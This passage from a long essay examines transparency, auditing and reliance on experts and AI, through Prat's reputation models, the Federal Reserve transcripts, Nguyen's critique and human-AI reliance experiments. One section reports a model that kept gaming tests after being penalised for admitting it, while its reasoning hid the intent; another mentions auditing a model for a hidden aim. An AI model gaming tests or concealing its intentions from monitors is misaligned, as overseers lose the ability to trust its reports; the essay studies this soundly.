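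Someone in CK's position should probably use the GDPR for now. That could change too, since a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Who can read what gets disclosed

Rights like these help a person question a decision about herself. In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk doubts that these rights give citizens much control over the systems governments use. An explanation that tells people only what to change also gives the government power over how they live. Pamuk imagines a child-protection program that tells parents what they must do to get their child back, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. They would have little choice but to obey, and no way to find out whether the advice made sense.

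Fuller technical disclosure creates a different problem, because only experts can interpret it, and governments often hire these experts from the companies that built the systems. Officials and the public then depend on people who have interests of their own and whom voters can't hold to account. Pamuk would rather have governments justify each system as a whole, including who benefits from it and who bears the burdens, by standards that citizens can dispute. Such a justification wouldn't have told CK why she was refused, but it might have started an argument about whether anybody's address should count against them when they want a phone.

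Independent experts can interpret only what developers publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores leading AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. The scores measure only disclosure, so a company could score well by publishing a full account of a bad system.

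The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It found no information about testing by anyone outside the company that developed them for 23 of the 30.

### What to ask an auditor

When outside auditors have tested an agent, a judge who can't follow the technical part of their report can still ask how they worked. Their access limits what they could have found. In Anthropic's search for a hidden aim, one team could only send the model messages, while the other teams had its weights and training data. If the first team had reported finding nothing, that would have meant much less than the same report from the others. The judge should also ask whether the auditors chose their own tests and whether they examined the version she would be using.

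She should then find out who paid them and who could have stopped them from publishing. A developer's money doesn't make a report false, and often nobody else will pay. What the auditors would lose by reporting a fault matters most, as on Hardin's account of trust. A firm that gets most of its income from one developer could lose that income. A firm with forty clients risks less by offending one, unless all forty would prefer a lenient auditor.

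The most revealing question to ask auditors may be what result they would have reported as a failure, and whether they decided this before they began. Suppose an auditor writes that a hospital's diagnostic program "performed well across all groups of patients". If she had committed beforehand to failing any program that missed more than 2% of tumours in any group, the hospital can compare that limit with the percentage its own doctors miss. If she had set no limit, she could have written the same sentence about a program that missed 6% of tumours in women under forty.

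The hospital can also ask how many programs she has failed. If she has passed all fifty she examined, perhaps only confident developers hire her, or perhaps almost any program would meet her standard.

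## How being observed changes the agent

If an auditor knows that hospitals will ask how many programs she has failed, she has a reason to fail a few whether or not they deserve it, which makes her answer less useful. Other kinds of inspection can have the same effect, because an agent who knows what the judge will look at can change it. Sometimes the judge wants the change, as when a broker stops buying coal because her client reads the list of holdings. But the agent may also do worse work and reveal less about himself.

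In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat uses a simple model to work out when this happens. He distinguishes seeing an agent's *action* from seeing its *consequences*. For a fund manager, the action is the choice of shares and the consequence is the return. A track record contains consequences, while the action is part of how the agent does the job.

### The adviser who always says A

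Suppose a client has to prepare for one of two situations, A or B, and A occurs 70% of the time. She hires an adviser, who receives a private signal about which one will occur. Half of all advisers are experts, whose signal is always right. The other half have a signal that is right half the time. Nobody, including the adviser, knows which kind he is. He cares only about whether the client thinks he is an expert.

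If the agent passes on his signal, he will be right 75% of the time. If he always assumes A, he will be right 70% of the time, so the client wants him to follow his signal.

Now suppose she hears the advice but never finds out whether it was right. An expert's signal is A 70% of the time, and a non-expert's is A 50% of the time. If she assumes that the adviser reports his signal honestly, the chance that he is an expert is

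after he says A: (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 58%

after he says B: (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 37.5%

Saying B would damage his reputation even when his signal is B, so he always says A. He is then right only 70% of the time. A client who understands this learns nothing about him from hearing A, so her estimate stays at 50%. The adviser gains nothing either. But he can't go back to being honest, because as soon as she believed his reports, he would again do better by saying A.

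If the client also sees the results, the adviser now does better by following his signal. An expert is never wrong, so a single mistake shows that the adviser isn't one, while a correct answer raises the chance that he is to 67%. When his signal is B, B will occur 56% of the time. The client will then, on average, put the chance that he is an expert at 37.5% if he says B, compared with 29% if he says A.

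She doesn't have to see every result to keep him honest. When his signal is B, saying B earns him 37.5% on average whether or not she sees the result. Saying A earns him 58% if she doesn't see it and 29% if she does. He therefore does better by saying B as long as she sees the result at least 71% of the time.

Prat proves a general version of this. The more likely the observer is to see the consequences, the more often she can see the action without encouraging the agent to conform. He suggests that governments should therefore not reveal a decision before people can observe its effects. The public can read the provisions of a health reform at once, for example, but may wait years to find out whether it worked. Prat notes that even Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

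### When seeing the action does harm

Hearing the advice does the client no harm once she sees the results, but in other cases seeing the agent's action is harmful even when the results are public. Prat's 2004 draft of *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* gives the example of a fund manager choosing between high-tech shares and blue chips, the shares of large, established companies. The 2005 version supplies suitable numbers.

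Suppose that high-tech shares and blue chips are equally likely to do better next year, and that half of all managers are good. A good manager always receives the right signal when high-tech shares are going to do better, but his signal is right only half the time when blue chips are. A bad manager's signal is right half the time in both cases. On average, a manager who follows his signal picks the better shares 62.5% of the time.

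If an investor sees what the manager bought and which shares did better, and believes that he followed his signal, she should put the chance that he is good at:

| | High-tech shares did better | Blue chips did better |
|---|---|---|
| He bought high-tech shares | 67% | 50% |
| He bought blue chips | 0% | 50% |

Buying high-tech shares never makes the manager look worse and may make him look better, so he will buy them whatever his signal, and be right only half the time. If the investor saw only whether the fund had done well, a success would raise her estimate to 60% and a failure would lower it to 33%. (Prat gives 40% for a failure, which doesn't fit his other figures.) The manager would then follow his signal. This works only if the investor can't work out his choice from share prices. She could do that easily with two kinds of share, but it is much harder with a fund that holds hundreds.

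Prat calls the signal that speaks better for the agent's ability the *smart* one. It is "high-tech" for the manager and A for the adviser. When the results are public, seeing the action does harm only if one signal is much smarter than the other. If A is the smart signal, seeing the action is harmless when

expert's edge in B ÷ expert's edge in A ≥ odds of A × (false A signals ÷ true A signals)

and harmful otherwise. The expert's edge in a situation is how much more often he gets the right signal there than a non-expert does. "True A signals" is the share of advisers whose signal is A when A occurs, and "false A signals" is the share whose signal is A when B occurs. If B is the smart signal, the letters change places.

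The adviser passes this test. An expert has an edge of 50 percentage points in both situations, so the left side is 1. The right side is (70 ÷ 30) × (25 ÷ 75), or about 0.78. The missing results caused all the harm in the adviser's case. The fund manager fails the test because a good manager has no edge when blue chips do better, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.67. He would pass if good managers received the right signal in at least 75% of the years when blue chips did better.

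Prat assumes that even an expert's signal is sometimes wrong and that a non-expert's is slightly better than chance. Neither example meets these assumptions, as he says of his own, but small changes would fix them. If an expert adviser's signal were right 99% of the time and a non-expert's 51%, both sides of the comparison would still come out the same way.

An investor who would do better without seeing the portfolio may need a rule that prevents her from looking, because she may find it hard to keep a promise not to. Once the manager has bought the shares, looking can only add to what she knows about him. The temptation is greatest when one possible signal suggests much more ability than the other, which is also when a manager who expects her to look will ignore his signal.

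This result gives the broker's client no reason to stop reading the list of holdings. Prat's manager has no stake in which shares he buys and only wants to seem competent. But the client worried that his broker might buy coal for the commission, and hiding her purchases would make that easier. Prat cites an earlier result by Bengt Holmström that more information about an agent never hurts when the danger is that he will serve himself and his contract can reward or penalise whatever the other party observes.

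Some evidence suggests that the problem affects real funds. In 1992, Josef Lakonishok and colleagues found that American pension funds had earned less on their shares than mutual funds, although professionals watch pension funds more closely. Companies that choose a pension fund manager ask about strategy, while mutual fund investors typically look only at yearly returns. Prat notes that this fits his prediction, but the funds differ in other ways that could also explain the gap.

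Letting people see the consequences of an expert's decisions can also make those decisions worse, as Fox and Van Weelden (2012) show in *Costly transparency*. An expert who knows that the results will come out may act on whichever possibility is most likely, which is harmful if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a lump is cancer, and that missing a cancer would be ten times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary biopsy. The patient should want the biopsy. But if the doctor's reputation depends on how often she turns out to be right, she does better by advising against it, since there is an 80% chance that the lump isn't cancer.

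Fox and Van Weelden also find that when one situation is likely enough beforehand, observing both the action and its consequences is never best. An observer who benefits from seeing the consequences would then do better without also seeing the action.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the United States. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept written transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same with future ones.

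*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used this accident to compare how members spoke before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words. It analysed 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006, all chaired by Alan Greenspan, who had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

A simple comparison of the two periods could mislead, because the economy also changed and gave members different things to talk about. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so newcomers have more reason to worry about what a transcript will reveal. If nothing but the economy had changed, the difference between the two groups should have stayed roughly the same.

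They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members described the state of the economy, using material they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare. Extra preparation should show up mainly in the first part, and conformity in the second.

To measure preparation, they counted how often members used numbers and talked about data. To measure conformity, they used a program that groups words that tend to appear together into topics. They picked the topics that predicted disagreement with Greenspan about interest rates, then measured how many of these a member covered and how closely the member's mix matched the committee's average. On one of their scales, if the committee split its time equally between inflation and jobs, a member who did the same would score 1, and a member who spoke only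 about inflation would score 0.71.

After the change, meetings became more scripted and quantitative, with less back-and-forth. Compared with experienced members, newer members used more numbers in the first part and covered a wider range of topics. In the second part, they spoke less often, covered fewer topics, stayed closer to what others were discussing and used less language associated with dissent. Publication seems to have made newer members prepare and conform more.

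To weigh these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members talked about. Newer members became more influential after the change, particularly with Greenspan. The researchers infer that newer members' remarks contained more information than before, and that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

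The study measured what members said, not whether they chose better interest rates, so it is good evidence that publication changed the discussion but weaker evidence that it improved the decisions. A member can quote figures to look well prepared, and colleagues may take up a topic without learning anything useful from it.

Some of the discussion may also have moved outside the meetings, but private talks with the governors probably don't explain the findings. Greenspan used to visit the other governors in their offices before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. The presidents of the regional banks, who worked in other cities, had fewer opportunities for such talks, and the results were stronger when Hansen and colleagues looked only at them.

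The conformity is a little surprising given Prat's model, since after five years readers of a transcript know how the economy turned out. But they don't know how it would have turned out with a different interest rate, so they still can't easily tell who was right. The adviser in Prat's model also doesn't know whether he is an expert. In other models that Hansen and colleagues discuss, people who know their own ability may contradict the majority to look confident. Newer members are probably less sure of their ability, which would help explain why they conformed.

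### Reasons made for outsiders

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that demands for openness can make people less honest. In a passage that Nguyen quotes in *Transparency is Surveillance*, she says that people who know everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". For example, an employer might write a bland reference, or a head teacher might write a report from which parents learn nothing. Economists' models usually treat an action as something an observer can see, whereas O'Neill was more concerned with what happens when people have to explain themselves.

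Nguyen makes this argument about experts. A doctor may choose a treatment by trained instinct, then record a reason that fits the official criteria. The patient gets the treatment the doctor thought best, but anyone who inspects the file learns the wrong reason for it.

Nguyen thinks that openness to the public can do more damage than this, by changing what experts do. His first argument runs as follows:

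1. Openness to the public requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts can't follow many of the experts' real reasons.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

He supports the second step with examples of skill that people can't fully put into words. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance, from some combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact, that a baby needs immediate attention. If she could act only on reasons she could explain to a layperson, she would have to reason more like a beginner.

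How much the pressure distorts an agent's choices depends on how closely outsiders can check. When members of Congress suspected favouritism at the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds American artists, they pointed out that the plays it supported sold few tickets. The agency couldn't fake higher sales. It could have chosen the best plays among those likely to sell reasonably well. Or it could have started choosing plays *because* they would sell, which would have replaced its own idea of good theatre with the measure that Congress understood.

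Nguyen cites research suggesting that this last change happens. When a magazine began ranking American law schools, administrators at first weighed their school's position against other things they valued. Within a decade, most seemed to treat the ranking as their main goal.

A bad measure can also make good work look like failure. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A government that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so its rating would suffer.

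Nguyen's second argument concerns reasons that depend on shared experience rather than training. He describes a university support group for LGBTQ+ students that wanted to set up spaces reserved for them. The group had to justify this to administrators, few of whom had lived with the harassment that made such spaces seem necessary. The administrators understood the reasons in outline, but gave them much less weight than the group did and saw the plan as discriminatory. Nguyen fears that such groups will hide such reasons or stop acting on them.

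The example shows that outsiders can underestimate a reason, but not that insiders always weigh it correctly. The administrators' concern about excluding other students was also a reason, and the group's experience didn't make its members authorities on that.

Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption, bias and incompetence, and says that people may need a great deal of it when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. But he argues that expertise and corruption both operate where outsiders can't see. An arts official who gives money to an unknown cartoonist may have recognised a rare talent, or may be helping a friend from art school. A rule that stops officials from funding their friends will often stop them from funding rare talent too.

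One reply is to check experts' results and leave their reasoning alone. The hospital could count how many of the babies the paediatrician picked out were ill, and how many sick ones she missed. Nguyen agrees that this can work where outsiders can recognise success, such as a bridge staying up. But he warns that outsiders often choose the wrong measure. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, long gave better scores to charities that spent less on administration. This seemed sensible to donors, but it pushed charities to hire too few people to do the work properly.

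Another reply is that other experts could do the inspecting. Nguyen thinks this reduces the harm, since experts are less likely to misunderstand what they see. But some inspectors may go easy on an industry they hope will employ them later.

Nguyen largely grants the reply that matters most to the broker's client. His first argument is weakest when the expert's job is to serve someone else's values, because that person knows those values better than the expert does. A patient, for example, knows better than his doctor how he wants to spend his last year. Nguyen applies the same point to COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, because people who are good at building such programs don't necessarily know more than others about fairness.

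The client can therefore ask questions that don't interfere with the broker's skill. The broker may be unable to explain why a company's accounts made her uneasy, much as the paediatrician can't fully explain what she saw. But she can say who pays her and whether she would have bought the same fund without the commission. She may lie or be mistaken, but she doesn't have to simplify her expertise to answer.

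### Training on a model's reasoning

Inspection can also make an AI model's written reasoning less revealing of its intentions. Suppose a developer notices that a model sometimes writes that it will make a program's tests pass without fixing the program, and then does so. If the developer penalises such sentences during training, the model might stop cheating, or it might only stop writing them. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model trained with penalties for signs of cheating in its reasoning went on cheating but no longer revealed the intention there.

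The result resembles O'Neill's worry about experts who invent reasons, but the cause is different. Prat's adviser distorts his advice because he expects the client to judge him by it. Training can distort what a model says without any such expectation, because it makes whatever scored well more common. If the penalty falls more reliably on honest descriptions of cheating than on cheating itself, training can remove the descriptions first, even if the inspection is kept secret from the model.

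Training on reasoning can make it more or less informative, depending on what earns the reward. Bakker and Anwar's extra training stage made it more informative because it rewarded informative reasoning. A penalty for alarming sentences rewards reasoning that looks harmless, whether or not it is informative.

A developer can also read the model's reasoning without letting it affect the training score. This is easier than what Prat asks of the investor, who has to avoid looking at all because her opinion is the manager's reward. But a developer who dislikes the reasoning and keeps adjusting the training until the worrying passages disappear is still selecting for reasoning that looks harmless, though more slowly. Training that scores only final answers may also affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

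## Deciding how far to rely on the agent

Checking an agent takes time and can change how it behaves, so whether a check is worthwhile depends on what the judge could gain or lose by relying on the agent.

Suppose that, over their whole relationship, the client would gain 5 by using the broker if she is loyal and lose 100 if she isn't, compared with leaving his money in a savings account. The units might be thousands of euros. If p is the chance that she is disloyal, then

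expected result = 5 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

This is positive only if p is below 5 ÷ 105, or about 4.8%. In the earlier example, 300 honest trades left the chance of disloyalty at 7.6%, so the client should turn the broker down even though she is very probably loyal. Checking her methods and reasons can reverse this decision, but only if disloyal brokers fail the check often enough:

| What the client has seen | Chance of disloyalty | Expected result |
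|---|---|---|
| 300 honest trades | 7.6% | −3.0 |
| The trades, and a pass on a check that disloyal brokers pass four times in five | 6.2% | −1.5 |
| The trades, and a pass on a check that disloyal brokers pass one time in five | 1.6% | +3.3 |

The client learns something from the weaker check, but it is worth nothing to him because he will turn the broker down whether she passes or fails. A check can change his decision only if disloyal brokers pass it no more than about 61% of the time. He should be willing to pay up to 3.1 for the stronger check, slightly less than 3.3 because she might fail, and he would then gain nothing.

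Insight is therefore worth demanding when it could change the choice, and it can do so even for a judge who already intends to rely on the agent. If the client had put the chance of disloyalty at 1%, he would have hired the broker without the stronger check. The check would still have been worth 0.8 to him, because he would have avoided a bad decision if the broker had failed it.

He could also change the terms. If a guarantee limited his loss to 50, the threshold would rise to 9.1%, and he could hire her on her record alone. Investing half as much wouldn't help if it halved both the possible gain and the possible loss.

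### A child who hits her brother

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on what is decided, not on who decides it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but he accepts "I don't know" when she suddenly starts dancing. He thinks a general demand that AI be explainable is as odd as the same demand would be for children.

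On this view, a bank may use an opaque program to spot credit card fraud, since a false alarm at worst locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. Robbins also defends a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. Refusing someone a loan does require an explanation, so he thinks lenders shouldn't leave that decision to an opaque program.

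His examples of low-risk decisions are less safe than he suggests. He accepts an opaque program for classifying moles because a patient whose mole it labels malignant will simply have a biopsy, but a patient whose melanoma it misses may not get a biopsy. He says the emergency program can't cause harm, because without it the operator would have missed the same cases. But he admits in a footnote that operators might start to assume that nobody is having a cardiac arrest unless the program flags one.

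The broker example also suggests that it matters who decides. The possible gain and loss set the threshold at 4.8% for any broker, but whether a particular broker is below it depends on her. A client may need to know much more about a broker who earns commission than about one who doesn't.

Robbins also argues that someone can use an explanation to check a loan decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, he says, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning. But people can often recognise a bad reason, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, without being able to list all the good ones. Even a complete list wouldn't include the weight to give each consideration.

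### Sixteen hotel reviews

In these calculations, the client makes perfect use of what he learns. Real people may not, so researchers have tested whether people rely on AI more sensibly when they see more of how it works.

Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked roughly 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, people answered, saw a program's verdict and could then change their answer. Half of the people also saw which words had influenced the program.

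| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer when the program was right | 30% | 39% |
| Kept a right answer when the program was wrong | 72% | 69% |

The highlighting made people more willing to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. The small drop in the last row could be due to chance.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman cites this experiment as evidence that people can fail to benefit from an accurate program. The program was 86% accurate, yet people who saw only its verdicts went from 55.5% correct to 53.9%. However, Schemmer and colleagues had chosen the 16 reviews so that the program was right about exactly half of them. Anyone who had followed it every time would have scored 50%, so people lost nothing overall by sticking to their own judgement.

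Better evidence comes from an experiment by Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019), which Buijsman also describes. People told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while people told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. Feedback on the model's performance had a similarly limited effect. People agreed with it 85–90% of the time after seeing it get everything right, and about 75% of the time after seeing it get 55% right.

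An accuracy figure can be more useful than an explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment with hotel reviews. It measures two kinds of loss separately, one from following a program too often or too rarely and the other from following it in the wrong cases. People who saw the program's accuracy did about as well on the first measure as people who saw a heatmap of influential words, and better on the second.

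### The recruiters who stopped reading

Accuracy can also make people careless. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to pick out job applicants with good mathematical ability. He built the 44 applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each applicant had done in mathematics. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from a program that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was.

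Recruiters with the 75% program did better than those with the 85% program, spent more time on each application and followed the recommendations less often. The difference in performance was statistically clear only on a 10-point scale that accounted for recruiters' confidence. When Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions, the difference could have been due to chance.

Recruiters with either imperfect program did better on average than those without AI, and recruiters with the perfect one did best. Ethan Mollick overstates the result in a popular book, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, where he writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all".

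Dell'Acqua explains the carelessness with a simple model. A recruiter can accept the program's recommendation or make an effort to find the right answer. She makes the effort only if the chance that the program is wrong is greater than the burden of checking, measured as a share of what a right decision is worth to her. Suppose that burden is 10%. If the program has an 85% chance of being right about an applicant, she checks and gets it right. If a better program has a 95% chance of being right, she accepts its recommendation and is wrong one time in twenty.

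The recruiter in this model is being reasonable. With the better program, she gets 95% of the value of a right decision for no effort, while checking would leave her with 90% after subtracting 10% for the effort. But a bad hire also hurts her employer, who might have preferred her to check. An employer who wants more checking can make it easier or reward it, which seems a better remedy than buying a worse program.

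### Why someone who wants only results might want explanations

Buijsman draws on these experiments in an argument aimed at people who, like London, think that accuracy matters more than explanation:

1. If only outcomes matter, what counts is how good the final decisions are, not how accurate the program is.
2. In high-stakes work, a person usually makes the final decision.
3. People often ignore accurate programs or follow them when they are wrong.
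4. Explanations would make a program's advice easier to check, and its mistakes easier to challenge and correct.
5. People who care only about outcomes therefore have a reason to want explanations.

The first three steps are convincing. In another study he cites, 758 consultants worked with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model helped them invent products, but on a business problem where it lacked some of the context, those who used it gave 23% worse answers. A short training session in using the model made this drop larger.

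The fourth step is harder to defend, because most of the explanations researchers have tested made little or no difference. Buijsman answers that these explanations did not help people understand the program. People who saw them were usually no better at predicting what it would do next, though understanding it should have made them better.

An experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) is a problem for this answer. They asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see how the model calculated its estimate, while others saw only the result. When the model was simple, those who could see the calculation were better at predicting its estimates, so they did understand it. But they were no more inclined to follow it when that would have helped, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had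 too much information to deal with.

Newer experiments have had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language to AI advice increased the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations made people follow the advice more often whether it was right or wrong, which helps as long as the advice is mostly right. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl found that explanations changed how fair people thought a program was but didn't help them tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones.

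### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on ai systems during decision-making* describes five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money they could earn. The paper suggests that some explanations in earlier studies had no effect because they didn't make the AI's answer much easier to check.

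This fits Dell'Acqua's model. When the explanation is a route drawn through a maze, anyone can check it by following the route. A list of influential words in a hotel review doesn't help much, because the reader still doesn't know whether fake reviewers use the word "Chicago" more often.

People may be persuaded by a chatbot's fluent explanations without checking them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. People were less likely to accept wrong answers when the chatbot cited its sources or when the explanation contained a visible contradiction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of an AI system's explanations reported relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence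 reported relying on it less. This is a correlation, and people who were already suspicious may have gone looking for the evidence.

There is a case for Buijsman's fourth step if the explanation gives people something they can check. He accepts that his argument has limits, since someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to object to an opaque program if people get better results with it than they would with an explainable one.

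He would rather use such programs differently. In one Swedish study, a radiologist and an AI system each read breast scans independently, and a woman had further tests if either found something suspicious. A program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests tests that would reduce the doctor's uncertainty but doesn't make the diagnosis. The doctor can then explain her diagnosis by pointing to the test results, even if nobody knows why the program suggested those tests.

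This helps ensure that the doctor's explanation is sound, but it protects the patient less well. If the sepsis program never suggests a particular test, the doctor may give a sound explanation of the wrong diagnosis. She needs to be able to think of the missing test herself, and Buijsman acknowledges this when he assumes that doctors will keep that skill.

### Trusting as not looking

A doctor who studies the explanation of every diagnosis doesn't seem to trust the program very much. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, make this the centre of their account. On their view, a person trusts something fully when she believes it is trustworthy and, *because* of that belief, relies on it with little or no monitoring. They describe four doctors who use the same program:

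| | Hardly monitors the program | Monitors it closely |
|---|---|---|
| **Has good grounds for thinking it trustworthy** | Has used it many times and knows what mistakes it makes | Finds it useful, but only if someone watches for obvious errors |
| **Has no good grounds** | Likes the interface, or has heard colleagues praise it | Started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

Suppose one doctor trusts a program because she has used it many times, and another trusts it because he likes the interface. Ferrario and Loi think only the first doctor's trust is justified. Both doctors check the program equally often, so how often doctors check a program doesn't show whether they are right to trust it.

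This notion of trust is less demanding than Baier's. By this standard, people can trust an alarm clock, although they don't expect it to care about them. But it does capture whether people stop looking, which the experiments measure.

It also leads Ferrario and Loi to conclude that a doctor who examines the program's explanation for each diagnosis is trusting the program less, because examining an explanation is a form of monitoring. This contradicts the common view that explanations build trust in AI. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes the same conflict between explanation and trust as one between attitudes. To use an explanation well, a person has to keep asking questions, whereas trusting a system means putting such questions out of mind.

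Ferrario and Loi resolve this by considering the patient's trust in the doctor and the program together, rather than the doctor's trust in the program. Suppose a dermatologist and a program disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer. The program is more accurate than he is on average, so he hesitates to overrule it. He then sees a map of the parts of the image that influenced the program, and none of them are near the mole, so he goes with his own judgement. His patient now has more reason to trust the two of them together because the dermatologist didn't fully trust the program.

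The patient can stop looking only if the dermatologist really does examine the maps. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters suggests that he will examine them less often as the program improves.

People should also be able to separate the two attitudes in time, by examining an agent carefully before relying on it and then monitoring it less. Ferrario and Loi give explanations only a minor part in this. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults, but say that tests of reliability, which don't need explanations, are what ultimately justify trust in the program. The asthma rule is a counterexample, because people found it by reading the model, and more tests on similar records would have missed it. An explanation can justify less monitoring later if it rules out a fault that the available tests would miss.

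### When to stop, and when to start again

The client can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop checking. After the broker passes the stronger check, a second one, equally good and independent of the first, would be worth about 1.3 to him. If she passed that too, a third would be worth less than 0.3. If each check costs him 0.5, he should make the second and skip the third. But the checks have to be different, because a broker who talked her way through one interview will probably talk her way through another. After an interview, he might look at who pays her instead.

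After that he can rely on occasional spot checks. Buijsman describes a health insurer that lets a program pay straightforward claims, has employees decide the rest without its help, and regularly checks some of the program's payments. Suppose the insurer checks one automatic payment in 20 at random, and a fault affects one in 50. Its staff will find a faulty payment about once in every 1,000 automatic payments. A large insurer may make that many in a day, whereas a broker's client might wait years to find a fault. Spot checks therefore suit frequent, similar decisions better than rare opportunities for betrayal.

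The client should start checking again when something his earlier evidence depended on changes. For example, the broker's firm might introduce commissions, or she might announce her retirement, which would remove her reason to protect the relationship. A hospital should recheck its diagnostic program when the developer replaces it with a new version, or when the hospital begins to treat a different group of patients. A mistake that nobody can explain is also a good reason to check again, even if the total number of mistakes is still within the expected range.

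Higher stakes can be a reason to reconsider relying on the agent, even if the agent hasn't changed. If the client's possible loss rose from 100 to 400 while his possible gain remained 5, the threshold would fall to about 1.2%, and the broker's 1.6% would no longer be low enough.

It is safer to choose these triggers beforehand, because people who have stopped checking may not notice that they should start again. In an experiment by Nicolas Spatola (2024), which Buijsman describes, people solved puzzles with a chatbot's help. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and their reliance didn't fall when it began to make more mistakes. Warnings aren't a dependable substitute for choosing triggers beforehand. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports a 400-person trial of a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was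 unsure about, and advice that only implied the answer. Each made people less likely to accept wrong answers in at least some cases, but none reliably helped them tell when to accept the advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after misjudging whether to rely on it.
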